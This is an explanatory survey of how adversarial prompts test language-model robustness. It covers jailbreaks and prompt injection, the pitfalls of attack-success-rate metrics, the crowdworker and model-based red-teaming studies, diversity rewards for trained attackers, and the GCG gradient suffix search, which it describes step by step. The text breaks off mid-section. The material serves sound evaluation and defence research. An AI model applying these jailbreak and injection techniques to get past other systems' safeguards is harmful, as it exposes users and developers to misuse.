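# Human-written and automatically searched adversarial prompts in tests of model robustness

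## How adversarial prompts are used to measure robustness

An adversarial prompt is an input meant to make an AI model break its rules or its user's instructions. People write some of these prompts, and programs search for others. In a practice called red-teaming, companies that build language models attack their own systems with such prompts, or invite outsiders to do so, to find failures before someone else exploits them. A model is robust to the extent that the attacks fail, and developers now publish these results when they release a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, for instance, reports that the company found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, and it gives separate results for prompt injection.

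Most attacks in the field are jailbreaks or prompt injections. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who wants help that the developer trained the model to refuse. In a prompt injection, the attacker plants an instruction that hijacks the model's task. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, traces prompt injection to the way applications join trusted instructions and untrusted text into a single input. In a direct injection, the attacker types the instruction into the application. In an indirect injection, the attacker puts it in material that the model reads while working for a user, such as an email or a web page, and that user is usually the victim. Indirect injection matters most for agents, models that act through software tools, because a hijacked agent can send files or run programs.

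Tests also differ in what the attacker can see. An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights (its learned numerical parameters) and can use anything computed from them. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and see outputs, sometimes with the probabilities the model assigned to them. Members of the public who attack a commercial chatbot have black-box access. Evaluators run white-box tests, which give the attacker more access than most real attackers have, to learn how well a system would withstand a very well-equipped attacker.

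An evaluator can use a static attack set, which is a fixed list of prompts given to every model, or an adaptive attack, revising the prompts in response to the particular model or defence. In both cases, a judge decides whether each reply counts as a failure. The judge may be a person, a list of refusal phrases or another language model, and the choice can change the result greatly. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) scored one family of attacks at 96.0% with a judge that only looked for refusal phrases and at 2.7% with a language model that graded the content.

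### Three sources of attacks, one loop

Attacks come from people, gradient search and other language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), a study of twelve published defences, describes all these attacks as a four-step loop. The attacker proposes prompts, scores the results, selects the most promising candidates and updates the approach before the next round.

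A human attacker works by trial and error, writing a prompt, reading the refusal, keeping whatever wording seemed to get furthest and forming a new guess about what triggered the refusal. Gradient search follows a similar process numerically. It proposes replacement tokens (words or pieces of words) using the model's internal derivatives, which indicate how changing particular tokens would shift the output. It then scores the candidates, keeps the best and repeats. This requires white-box access to at least one model, though the attacker may then try the finished prompt on another.

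The third source needs only queries to the target model. Vassilev and colleagues describe its basic arrangement as an attacker model, a target model and a judge. Methods differ in how they update the attack. In the simplest, the attacker model is given a record of its failed prompts and generates new ones. An evolutionary program keeps a population of prompts and uses a language model to mutate the better ones. Reinforcement learning changes the attacker model's weights so that it becomes more likely to produce prompts like the successful ones.

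The three differ in the number of proposals and the amount of information in each score. A person may try a few dozen prompts and learn a good deal from each reply, while a program may try many thousands and get little more than a number each time.

### Two traditions of attack

Researchers brought two different expectations to language models. One, that algorithms would find attacks more reliably than people, came from work on image classifiers, programs that assign a label to a picture. Researchers have known since 2013 that tiny changes to an image, often invisible to a human, can make a classifier give the wrong label. Nobody would make such changes by hand, but pixel values are effectively continuous, so an algorithm can follow the gradient toward an image that the classifier mislabels. Success is also easy to define, because the attack works if the label changes. According to Nasr and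 colleagues, algorithms that needed little computation broke defences far more reliably than any human could, and people contributed by writing the attack code.

In computer security, by contrast, new attacks had come mostly from human ingenuity, even though practitioners use plenty of automated tools. The exceptions were problems that reduced to a simple search, such as password cracking or fuzzing (feeding a program large numbers of odd inputs until one crashes it). Most software flaws give an algorithm no gradient to follow, so an attacker has to understand what the designer assumed and then violate it.

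Attacks on language models resemble both image attacks and computer security. Like image classifiers, language models are neural networks with gradients, but text is discrete, so words cannot be adjusted gradually, and a small change of wording can shift the reply in ways that are hard to predict. Anyone who can write can also attack a language model. In 2025 Nasr and colleagues concluded that testing a language model's defences had more in common with computer security than with image attacks. That comparison no longer implies that people do the testing, because by September 2026 AI models were finding software vulnerabilities themselves. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes safeguards that let every user of Fable 5.1 search source code for such vulnerabilities.

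### What an attack success rate counts

Nearly every experiment in this field reports an attack success rate (ASR). Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that ASR usually means the share of the attacker's goals that are met rather than, as the name suggests, the share of attacks that succeed, and that papers differ in how many tries they allow for each goal.

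The same contest can produce very different ASRs, depending on what is counted. Suppose 50 people each make 20 attempts at each of 10 scenarios, where a scenario is one task with one forbidden outcome. If 200 of the 10,000 attempts succeed, the ASR per attempt is 2%. There are 500 pairings of a person with a scenario, and if 150 of them include at least one success, the ASR per scenario for a single attacker with 20 tries is 30%. If at least one of the 50 people succeeded in every scenario, the ASR per scenario for the whole group is 100%.

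The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, helped to analyse a public competition in which over 400 people made more than 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that at least one attack succeeded against every model. That result is almost no use for comparing the models, which differed sharply in how many attacks succeeded against them.

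Comparing attacks that were given different numbers of tries can make one look better than it is. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a comparison by Huang and colleagues, whose method of varying a model's sampling settings had scored 89% against 31% for a gradient search. The first method was scored on the best of 392 sampled replies per request, while the gradient search had only one reply. Chouldechova and colleagues then took 160 plain requests, with no attack applied, and sampled 50 replies to each from Llama 2 7B at a very random setting. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply passed the judge. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier evaluation had reached 88% on that model, with a slightly different judge. Part of the 83% reflects poor test material, since many of the 160 requests weren't clearly harmful. Even so, an attack that gets 50 tries should at least succeed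 more often than sampling 50 replies to the plain request.

### Repeated attempts

The arithmetic behind this is short. If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. If attempts are independent, all *k* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, and so

P(at least one success in *k* attempts) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If each attempt has an independent 2% chance of success, an attacker has about an 18% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, slightly over 50% in thirty-five, and about 87% (1 − 0.98^100) in a hundred. A model that resists 98% of attempts is therefore not very safe against someone who can keep trying for an afternoon.

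Actual success rates usually climb more slowly than the formula predicts. The security firm Gray Swan tested Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, against strong prompt injections. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. Starting from 4.7%, the formula predicts 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred.

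The main reason is that scenarios differ in difficulty. The table compares two imaginary tests with the same 2% success rate per attempt.

| Attempts per scenario | Every scenario has *p* = 2% | Half have *p* = 4%, half have *p* = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 18% | 17% |
| 100 | 87% | 49% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 50% |

In the right-hand column, attempts are still independent within each scenario, but they are correlated when averaged over scenarios. A tester who doesn't know which scenarios are hard should therefore treat each failure as evidence of being in a hard one, and lower their estimate of the next attempt's chance of success.

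*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) tested this on real jailbreaking data for 159 harmful requests. For each request, the chance that all *k* attempts failed shrank exponentially with *k*, as the formula requires. For most models, however, the negative logarithm of the success rate averaged over requests fell roughly as *k*^(−*b*), a power law. Once most requests have been jailbroken, that quantity is close to the share that have not, so with *b* = 0.5 an attacker needs four times as many attempts to halve that share. The paper proves that this happens when enough requests have a single-attempt success rate *p* very close to zero, with a density there proportional to *p*^(*b*−1). One model, Llama 3 8B, did not follow the power law because every request was jailbroken within the attempt budget, leaving no tail of very resistant requests.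 The exact shape of the curve is in dispute. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) rejects a clean power law, which is a reason to be careful about projecting from a hundred attempts to ten thousand.

Attempts can be dependent for other reasons too. An attacker who reads the replies gets better, so *p* rises over the session and the formula understates the danger. An attacker who repeats an identical prompt to a system that always gives the same reply has in effect made only one attempt. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) recommends checking for this by dividing the number of distinct replies by the number of attempts. Outside the laboratory, a company may notice the hundred failures and close the account.

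### Average-case and worst-case robustness

Average-case robustness describes how well a model withstands attacks drawn from a stated collection. Worst-case robustness describes how well it withstands the strongest attack that anyone could find within a stated attack budget, which is a limit on queries, computing, hours or money. If *s*(*a*) is the probability that attack *a* succeeds, the average case concerns the mean of *s*(*a*) over the collection, and the worst case concerns its maximum over the attacks that could be found within the budget.

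The average success rate of a set of attacks can be far from the success rate of its best attacks. In *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*, Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write 384 different attacks on an application and ran each one 50 times. Most of the attacks had success rates near zero, while a smaller group worked much more often. The mean is a fair estimate of how often a random attack would succeed, but a poor guide to what happens once an attacker has found one of the good ones and reuses it.

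Testers can estimate a model's average failure rate more precisely by running more prompts, but they can't compute its worst case because they can't list every possible prompt. The best attack found so far gives only a lower bound on the worst case, so a low score on a static set of attacks is weak evidence of security. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025) describes tests of an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack hijacked the agent 11% of the time. CAISI staff and red-teamers from the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks with that model in mind, developing them on some tasks and testing them on others, and the rate rose to 81%. The model had not changed, and its true worst-case rate may be higher still.

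The right measure of robustness depends on who is expected to attack. The average over realistic prompts is a sensible measure for casual misuse by many people who give up quickly, but not for a determined attacker, who needs only one working prompt.

### Four criteria for comparing sources of attacks

Evaluators also need to compare sources of attacks on coverage, transferability, realism and cost, because a high success rate alone does not make a source useful to them.

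Coverage is how much of the range of possible failures a set of attacks reveals. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, define it as the share of threat categories in which at least one attack succeeds, which is crude but usable. By that measure, a hundred rewordings of one jailbreak count once. The score depends heavily on who drew up the categories, and it doesn't fall when the attacks miss a kind of failure that nobody listed.

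Transferability is how well an attack found on one model works on another. We can learn about a closed model from results on an open one, where gradients are available, only if attacks transfer between them.

Realism is how closely the test attacks match what real attackers would send, given their access and effort. It can conflict with attack strength. For example, a white-box search may expose a flaw using a string that no outsider could have found. Whether that flaw is a concern depends on transferability, meaning whether attacks found on one model also work on another.

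The resources used to find adversarial prompts include people's time and prize money as well as queries and computing. Two methods that send the same number of queries can still need different amounts of computing. Nguyen and colleagues note that helper models and gradient calculations add work that a count of the target model's replies leaves out.

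## Crowdworkers and language models as attackers in 2022

In 2022 Anthropic published a study in which it paid several hundred people to attack its language models, and Google's DeepMind published one in which a language model attacked a chatbot. Researchers still build on both studies. One difficulty in both was that attackers paid or trained to produce successful attacks tend to repeat themselves.

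### Anthropic's crowdworkers

For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States, 307 through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and 17 through the freelancing site Upwork. They wrote 38,961 attacks, although about 50 people produced roughly 80% of them. Each attack was a conversation, usually of one to four turns, in which the worker tried to make an AI assistant say something harmful on a topic the worker chose. At every turn, the worker saw two replies and picked the more harmful one.

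The workers didn't know which of twelve models they were attacking. There were three sizes, with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters, and Anthropic prepared each size in four ways:

- The plain model had one example conversation in its prompt.
- The prompted model had 14 examples of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour.
- With rejection sampling, the prompted model wrote 16 replies and a separate scoring model, trained on the workers' choices between replies, passed on the two least harmful.
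- With reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), Anthropic trained the prompted model to write replies that the scoring model rated highly.

Nearly half of the attacks (17,739) targeted the 52-billion-parameter prompted model, because Anthropic needed that data to train the scoring model. The other eleven models received about 1,150 to 3,100 attacks each.

Ganguli and colleagues measured success in two ways. Workers rated each of their own attacks from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful), and by these ratings about 35% of attacks succeeded. The scoring model also scored every reply for harmlessness, and each conversation's lowest score counted as its result. On that score, RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew, while the other three types showed no trend with size. Rejection sampling was the hardest to attack at any size, partly because its replies tended to be evasive.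 The workers' ratings showed no clear trend with size for any type. I would put more weight on the workers' ratings, because Anthropic had trained the RLHF models to do well on the same score used to evaluate them.

The models prompted with 14 examples were no harder to attack than the plain ones. This was surprising because, in earlier tests with a static set of prompts, Anthropic had found that the same examples made models less toxic. Ganguli and colleagues suggest that the static prompts may have been less adversarial than people who could react to each reply.

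To check the ratings, three reviewers each re-rated 1,000 of the conversations. Agreement between the reviewers and the original attacker was low, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.32 on the five-point scale, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Reducing the scale to success or failure raised it to 0.49, and leaving out the original attacker raised it to 0.55. People who read the same conversation often disagreed about whether the attack had worked, which makes small differences between two models less meaningful.

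The reviewers also labelled the type of harm. The five most common were discrimination, hate speech, incitement to violence, non-violent unethical behaviour such as lying and cheating, and bullying. Of these, attacks seeking non-violent unethical behaviour succeeded relatively often, perhaps because they were subtler. A separate cluster of 916 attacks asked for personal information, and some of the addresses the models supplied were invented. "Other" was also a common label, so the 20 categories did not cover everything the workers found.

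The workers also missed some kinds of attack. None of them asked for malicious code, although the models had been trained partly on code. Anthropic's staff, attacking the models informally, found that an RLHF model would produce offensive text when asked to play a malevolent character, and the released data contained no attacks of this type. Some workers also reused templates, sending the same request for an insult with a word or two changed. Mechanical Turk workers earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for each set of five conversations, so reusing a template was a sensible way to earn more per hour.

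### DeepMind's question-writing model

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) used Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, instead of crowdworkers. Gopher wrote questions, a chatbot built on the same model answered them, and a smaller classifier estimated the probability that each answer was offensive. The researchers generated the questions in four ways, each after the first building on an earlier one.

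In zero-shot generation, Gopher produced 500,000 distinct questions by continuing a numbered list of questions to ask someone. Of these, 18,444 drew an offensive reply from the chatbot. Most were ordinary conversation starters, so these failures didn't depend on anyone trying to provoke it.

**Few-shot generation.** The researchers put five of the zero-shot questions into the prompt as examples. They sampled these with probability proportional to *e*^(*r*/*T*), where *r* is the classifier's estimate of how offensive the reply was and *T* was 0.1. This favoured questions that had drawn offensive replies, so one with *r* = 1 was about 22,000 times as likely to be chosen as one with *r* = 0.

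**Supervised learning.** They fine-tuned Gopher on the zero-shot questions that had worked, passing over the data only once to preserve variety.

**Reinforcement learning.** Starting from the fine-tuned model, they rewarded Gopher for each question according to how offensive the reply was.

For comparison, Perez and colleagues used 2,598 opening questions that paid human adversaries had written for the earlier Bot-Adversarial Dialogue dataset, and evaluated the same number from each automated method. They measured repetition with Self-BLEU, which compares each question's word sequences with those of 1,000 others from the same method and takes the closest match. A higher score means more repetition. The symbol α denotes the strength of a penalty explained below.

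| Source of questions | Offensive replies | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 3.7% | 42.3 |
| Few-shot | 7.7% | 44.3 |
| Supervised learning | 8.7% | 49.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.4 | 13.9% | 51.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.35 | 27.7% | 79.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.3 | 42.3% | 84.4 |
| Paid human adversaries | 11.7% | 48.5 |

The attacking model with the highest success rate, 42.3%, relied mostly on one kind of question. In the last of the reinforcement learning runs, 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", typically asking what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it. Most of the successes came from this one weakness, which a developer could patch without fixing the others. An evaluator who saw only the success rate would conclude that the chatbot was failing in many ways.

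These rates can't be compared with the 35% from Anthropic's crowd, since the target, the judge and the unit of counting all differ. In DeepMind's comparison, questions from the mildest reinforcement learning run were about as successful and as varied as the human questions. But 36% of the human questions were themselves offensive, compared with at most about 19% for any method that used the large Gopher. A classifier scored all the replies, so some of the recorded failures will be the classifier's mistakes.

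### The penalty for drifting

Without some restraint, reinforcement learning would have pushed Gopher towards asking its single best question every time. Perez and colleagues therefore penalised the attacker for drifting from the model it had started as. Leaving out details of the training algorithm, the attacker learned to maximise

(1 − α) · E[−log(1 − *r*)] − α · KL(*p* ‖ *p*₀).

The first term is the average reward. It grows steeply as *r*, the classifier's probability that the reply is offensive, approaches 1, but outputs without a question mark got a fixed reward of −3. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the attacker's probabilities *p* have moved from the starting model's probabilities *p*₀. The weight α sets the balance between the two terms.

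In an idealised case, where each question always draws the same reply and training reaches the exact optimum, the attacker's probability of asking a question is the starting probability multiplied by (1 − *r*)^(−(1−α)/α), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. If two questions were equally likely at the start, one with *r* = 0.99 and the other with *r* = 0.5, the first becomes about 350 times as likely as the second at α = 0.4, and about 9,200 times as likely at α = 0.3. This helps to explain why a small change in α made such a large difference to the results.

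The penalty preserves variety that the starting model already had, but it does not reward the attacker for finding new kinds of attack. A question unlike anything the starting model would generate receives a large penalty even if it works.

*No Offense Taken* (2023), a smaller replication, used GPT-2 Large, an early and much smaller language model, as the attacker. Its results depended heavily on the model from which training began. When reinforcement learning started from a model that already drew offensive replies 42% of the time, it raised the rate to 69% and Self-BLEU, a measure of how similar the questions are to one another, from 51 to 59. When it started from a model that succeeded 3.7% of the time, the rate reached only 4.2%, and the questions became slightly more varied.

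Raising the success rate doesn't always make the questions less varied. Perez and colleagues also tried few-shot generation with a 7-billion-parameter version of Gopher, favouring successful examples more and more strongly. Offensive replies rose from 4.3% with no examples to 13.4% at the strongest setting, while Self-BLEU rose only from 32.5 to 33.7. The questions generated at that setting did better than the paid adversaries' questions on both measures, although about 36% of them were themselves offensive, a share similar to that of the human-written questions. The severe repetition appeared when reinforcement learning raised the success rate well beyond 13.4%.

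### Rewarding attacks for being different

By late 2024 this was still the main complaint about automated attackers. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) describes them as tending either to repeat known strategies or to produce new attacks that don't work. The research it announced, which Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) published as *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, splits the problem into generating many different goals for the attacker and training the attacker to achieve whichever goal it is given.

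Goals are easy to produce because they don't have to work as attacks. For indirect prompt injection, Beutel and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo for long lists of things a hijacked model might do, such as including a particular link in its answer. For jailbreaks, they had a language model turn thousands of human attempts from an Anthropic dataset into goals. Each goal came with its own criterion, and a language model judged whether the target's reply met it. They call this a rule-based reward. It matters most for prompt injection, where no general classifier can recognize a failure. For example, answering a question about the capital of Australia is a failure only if the user asked for something else.

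The attacker then made a series of attempts at each goal, five during training, and could see its earlier ones. From the second attempt on, it earned more for differing from them. Differences of topic were supposed to come from the goals, so the researchers wanted this reward to respond only to style. They represented each attack as an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar texts close together, and subtracted the part of it that lay in the directions spanned by the goals. The reward was then

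*R*_div = 1 − max similarity(this attack, any earlier attack),

calculated on what remained. A further reward kept the first attempt close to an example written for its goal, and a length penalty stopped the attacker from padding its prompts to look different. The researchers multiplied the rewards together, so an attack had to do reasonably well on all of them.

Beutel and colleagues trained attacker models about the size of GPT-3.5 against GPT-4 Turbo. The table gives averages over three training runs and ten attempts per goal. They measured style diversity on the same stripped embeddings, and higher values mean more varied styles.

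| Attacker | Jailbreak success | Jailbreak style diversity | Injection success | Injection style diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted with one example, untrained | 1% | 0.67 | 2% | 0.78 |
| Rewarded for success, as in Perez | 96% | 0.05 | – | – |
| Earlier method with a novelty ("curiosity") reward | 69% | 0.21 | – | – |
| Goals, rule-based rewards and closeness to the example | 89% | 0.31 | 32% | 0.56 |
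| The same, plus a reward for any difference from earlier attempts | 86% | 0.38 | 42% | 0.50 |
| The same, plus a reward for difference in style only | 79% | 0.48 | 35% | 0.62 |

The full method's jailbreak success rate was 17 points lower than that of the attacker rewarded only for success, but its style diversity was roughly ten times as high. These success rates overstate how often the attacks met their goals, because they come from OpenAI's general moderation classifier, which checks whether a reply is unsafe in any way. When the researchers checked instead whether the reply met the particular goal, success fell to 15% for the version without repeated attempts and 3% for the two versions with them. The attacker had mostly learned to trigger the classifier without following its own instructions. In a separate test, closeness to the example increased diversity much more than the rule-based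 rewards did.

The injection results are better evidence that the approach works, because success there was measured only by the goal's own criterion. Training raised the attacker's success rate from 2% to between 32% and 42% while preserving much of the variety. The style reward's contribution is less certain, because its advantage over the simplest trained version, 0.62 against 0.56, is smaller than the variation between runs of that simpler version.

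### Later trained attackers

Later work has also removed the goal before measuring how much prompts differ, and has tested why this is needed. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CoFiBreak*, compared embeddings of jailbreak prompts. In one test, prompts that used different strategies for the same harmful request had an average similarity of 0.65, while prompts that used the same strategy for different requests averaged 0.35. An attacker rewarded for raw embedding distance could therefore earn most of its reward by changing the request rather than the strategy.

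Song and colleagues' *CoFiBreak* added a second diversity reward, for using named strategies that were rare among the attacker's other attempts at the same request. It gave both diversity rewards only when an attack was already fairly effective. With ten attempts per request, the attacker succeeded on 98.8% of a standard set of harmful requests against Llama 3.1 8B, the model it trained on. SEMA, an attacker trained for success alone, reached 97.1% with less than half the diversity. On three newer commercial models, *CoFiBreak* used 1.6 to 2.0 times as many distinct strategies as SEMA over the same number of successful attacks. On this evidence, the trade-off between success and diversity is much milder than it looked in 2022, at least when the reward defines difference well.

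Variety can also help an attacker on kinds of task it wasn't trained on. In one experiment in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), rewarding the attacker for attacks that differed from a reference set slightly lowered its success on the kinds of task used in training but raised it on others. With some settings, the reward also made training collapse, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

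*PIPETTE* (2026) reports that attackers trained for prompt injection could satisfy diversity rewards by rewording a few strategies. It therefore keeps a dictionary of the strategies found so far and gives a smaller reward for a successful attack that the dictionary already covers. Another option is to change the target during training so that earlier attacks stop working. In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), updating the defender delayed the loss of diversity, but the attackers had still converged by the 24th round. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, had more success by training OpenAI's attacker against many different defenders at once, after early runs against a single defender had often collapsed onto a narrow class of attacks.

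## Gradient search for attack suffixes

The attackers in both 2022 studies learned only from the target's replies. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang et al., 2023) introduced an attack that uses the model's gradients instead. The method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), leaves a harmful request unchanged and runs an automated search for a short string of tokens to add as a suffix. Earlier gradient methods for text had mostly failed against models with safety training.

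### How GCG works

A search needs a number to improve, and "was the reply harmful?" gives it only a yes or a no. GCG instead uses the probability that the reply begins with a fixed phrase agreeing to the request and restating it. If *x* is the whole input, suffix included, and *y*₁, …, *y*_H are the tokens of that opening, the search tries to minimise the loss

*L*(*x*) = −log *p*(*y*₁, …, *y*_H | *x*).

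The search targets an agreeable opening on the assumption that a model which has begun to agree will go on to comply. Zou and colleagues considered two other targets. Specifying a full harmful answer would tie the search to one wording when many would do. Specifying only the first word would be too loose, because a suffix that changed the subject to something harmless could also produce an agreeable first word.

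The search starts from an arbitrary suffix of 20 tokens and repeats four operations:

1. It calculates a gradient. The program represents each suffix token as a list of zeros as long as the vocabulary, with a single 1 marking the current token. The model's arithmetic treats that list like any other numbers, so one backward pass estimates, for every position and every token in the vocabulary, how the loss would change if that token were put there.
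2. It makes a shortlist of the 256 most promising tokens at each position, which gives 20 × 256 = 5,120 possible swaps.
3. It draws 512 of those swaps at random and runs the model on each to get the true loss. This is necessary because the gradient describes very small changes, and replacing a whole token is a large one, so the estimates are often wrong.
4. It keeps the one swap with the lowest loss and starts again from the new suffix.

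A run of 500 steps with 512 trials each makes 256,000 trials to choose 20 tokens. The gradient saves far more trials than that. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so trying every single-token swap would take 640,000 trials for one step, and there are roughly 10^90 possible suffixes.

In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues put the number of model evaluations in a run against two models at 513,000, which is consistent with 512 trials plus one gradient calculation per step on each model. They estimate that this is five to six orders of magnitude more than an attack on an image classifier needs. In *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024), finding one string took an average of 12 hours on a single A100, a data-centre graphics processor. Attacks on models with extra defensive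 training needed up to 3,000 steps, suffixes of up to 300 tokens and sometimes a human-written starting string.

GCG differs only slightly from AutoPrompt, a method from 2020, but the difference turned out to matter a great deal. AutoPrompt picks one position before each step and tries replacements there, while GCG spreads the same number of trials over all positions.

To find a suffix that worked on many requests, Zou and colleagues added up the losses for 25 requests and searched for one suffix that lowered the total. They added each new request only after the suffix worked on the earlier ones. They could also add up losses over several models, hoping that a suffix that worked on all of them would also work on a model whose weights they didn't have.

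### The 2023 results

Zou and colleagues tested GCG on AdvBench, their own benchmark of harmful requests and harmful strings. An attack for a harmful string succeeded only if the model produced that string exactly. They attacked Vicuna 7B, an open chatbot trained on conversations with ChatGPT, and Llama 2 7B Chat, which Meta had given much more safety training.

| Test | Vicuna, GCG | Vicuna, AutoPrompt | Llama 2, GCG | Llama 2, AutoPrompt |
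|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact string, a suffix for each | 88% | 25% | 57% | 3% |
| Request, a suffix for each | 99% | 95% | 56% | 45% |
| 25 requests, one shared suffix | 100% | 96% | 88% | 36% |
| 100 new requests, same shared suffix | 98% | 98% | 84% | 35% |

Both methods got Vicuna to comply with requests, so only the Llama 2 results show how much better GCG was at this task. The last row shows that GCG found a nearly universal jailbreak for each model. Unexpectedly, the shared suffix did better on Llama 2 than suffixes made for a single request, which should have been easier to find. Later tests found that results on Llama 2 vary a lot between runs, which may be the reason.

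Zou and colleagues had no access to the gradients of closed models, so they optimised suffixes on two sizes of the open chatbot Vicuna, and in one run also on two sizes of Guanaco, another open chatbot. They then sent the suffixes to commercial models with 388 new requests.

| Attack | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
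| Suffix from Vicuna (better of two) | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0% | 31.7% |
| Suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| Any of four suffixes | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

In the bottom row, whose results made the attack famous, a request counts as a success if any of four suffixes worked. PaLM 2 also gave eight replies to each prompt, so the attacker had up to 32 chances per request. Plain requests to PaLM 2 also had eight chances each and never succeeded, so the suffixes made a difference. But a single suffix succeeded on PaLM 2 only about half as often as the four combined in the bottom row.

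Transfer to closed models rose during the first half of a search and then began to fall, while the loss on the source models levelled off. Zou and colleagues interpreted this as overfitting, with the suffix coming to depend on peculiarities of the models it was optimised on. They also suspected that the GPT results made the method look better than it was, because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's replies and is therefore partly a copy of it. Research on image attacks had already shown that attacks transfer more easily between a model and its copies.

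One of the researchers took the requests that had failed on GPT-3.5 and spent at most 30 seconds rewording each by hand, keeping the suffix. Nearly all of them then succeeded.

### Re-tests of transfer

Meade, Patel and Reddy tested the transfer claim on 13 open models in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (2024). They ran GCG three times on each of three combinations of source models from the original work, for up to 24 hours a run. They measured the rise in ASR over the plain request, averaged over the three suffixes. The rise was zero for Gemma 7B, Llama 2 7B and one version of Starling 7B. The suffixes showed some transfer to MPT 7B and Guanaco 7B.

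The resistant models had all been trained on preferences between replies, through RLHF or a related method. GCG had little success against them even when it used their gradients. Suffixes optimised on Llama 2 13B raised its ASR by only 4 points on average, and suffixes optimised on either the 7B or 13B version of Llama 2 didn't reliably work on the other.

Models that had learned to refuse by imitating example replies were much weaker, though ordinary tests didn't show this. Meade and colleagues trained one such model on Llama 2's own replies. On plain requests it looked almost as safe as Llama 2, giving harmful answers to 0.2% of them, averaged over five benchmarks, but GCG broke it within the first few steps.

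Meade and colleagues don't think their results contradict the original ones. They reproduced some of them, including transfer to GPT-3.5, though they saw little transfer to GPT-4. Several differences help to explain the gap:

- Zou and colleagues reported their best suffixes, while Meade and colleagues mostly reported averages. When the latter repeated the Llama 2 7B experiment, their best of three suffixes worked on 59.7% of new requests, against the original 84%, and the average was 38.0%.
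- The original work detected success by looking for refusal phrases. The re-test used Llama Guard, a model trained to recognise harmful content.
- AdvBench is repetitive, with 25 requests that mention bombs. The re-test used a more varied selection.
- The re-test covered more models with preference training.

The target model probably matters most, because transfer varies widely between targets even when everything else stays the same. Jain and colleagues optimised suffixes on Vicuna and Guanaco and had success rates of 70% on Falcon 7B, 12% on MPT 7B and 4% on ChatGLM 6B. In *Can Reinforcement Learning Unlock the Hidden Dangers in Aligned Large Language Models?* (2024), a suffix that GCG had fitted to many requests on Vicuna worked on 87% of new requests to Mistral, as judged by checking responses for refusal phrases. Suffixes fitted to single requests worked 99% of the time on Vicuna and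 51% on Mistral.

The journal version of the re-test, *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2025), has a milder title and concludes that suffixes are "not consistently transferable". That seems right. Some suffixes transfer, but an evaluator can't tell in advance which ones. A suffix's failure on a closed model is also very weak evidence that the model would withstand a search using its own gradients.

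### Gibberish, perplexity filters and fluent attacks

GCG's suffixes usually look like nonsense, mixing word fragments, stray punctuation, pieces of code and several languages. *A Closer Look at Adversarial Suffix Learning for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2025) attributes this to the loss, which does not reward fluency. Senseless strings far outnumber sensible ones, so the search usually finds a senseless one.

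Some suffixes are partly readable. Zou and colleagues found fragments that read roughly like requests for the agreeing opening, although the search had started from an arbitrary string. *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* (2023) offers a possible explanation for why unreadable triggers work. In GPT-2's internal representations, they lay close to the meaningful text they had been optimised to produce, so the model may process them much as it would a readable prompt. This is still a hypothesis, and GPT-2 had no safety training for the triggers to overcome.

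Gibberish is easy to detect. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text:

PPL = exp(−(1/*n*) Σ log *p*(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ₋₁)).

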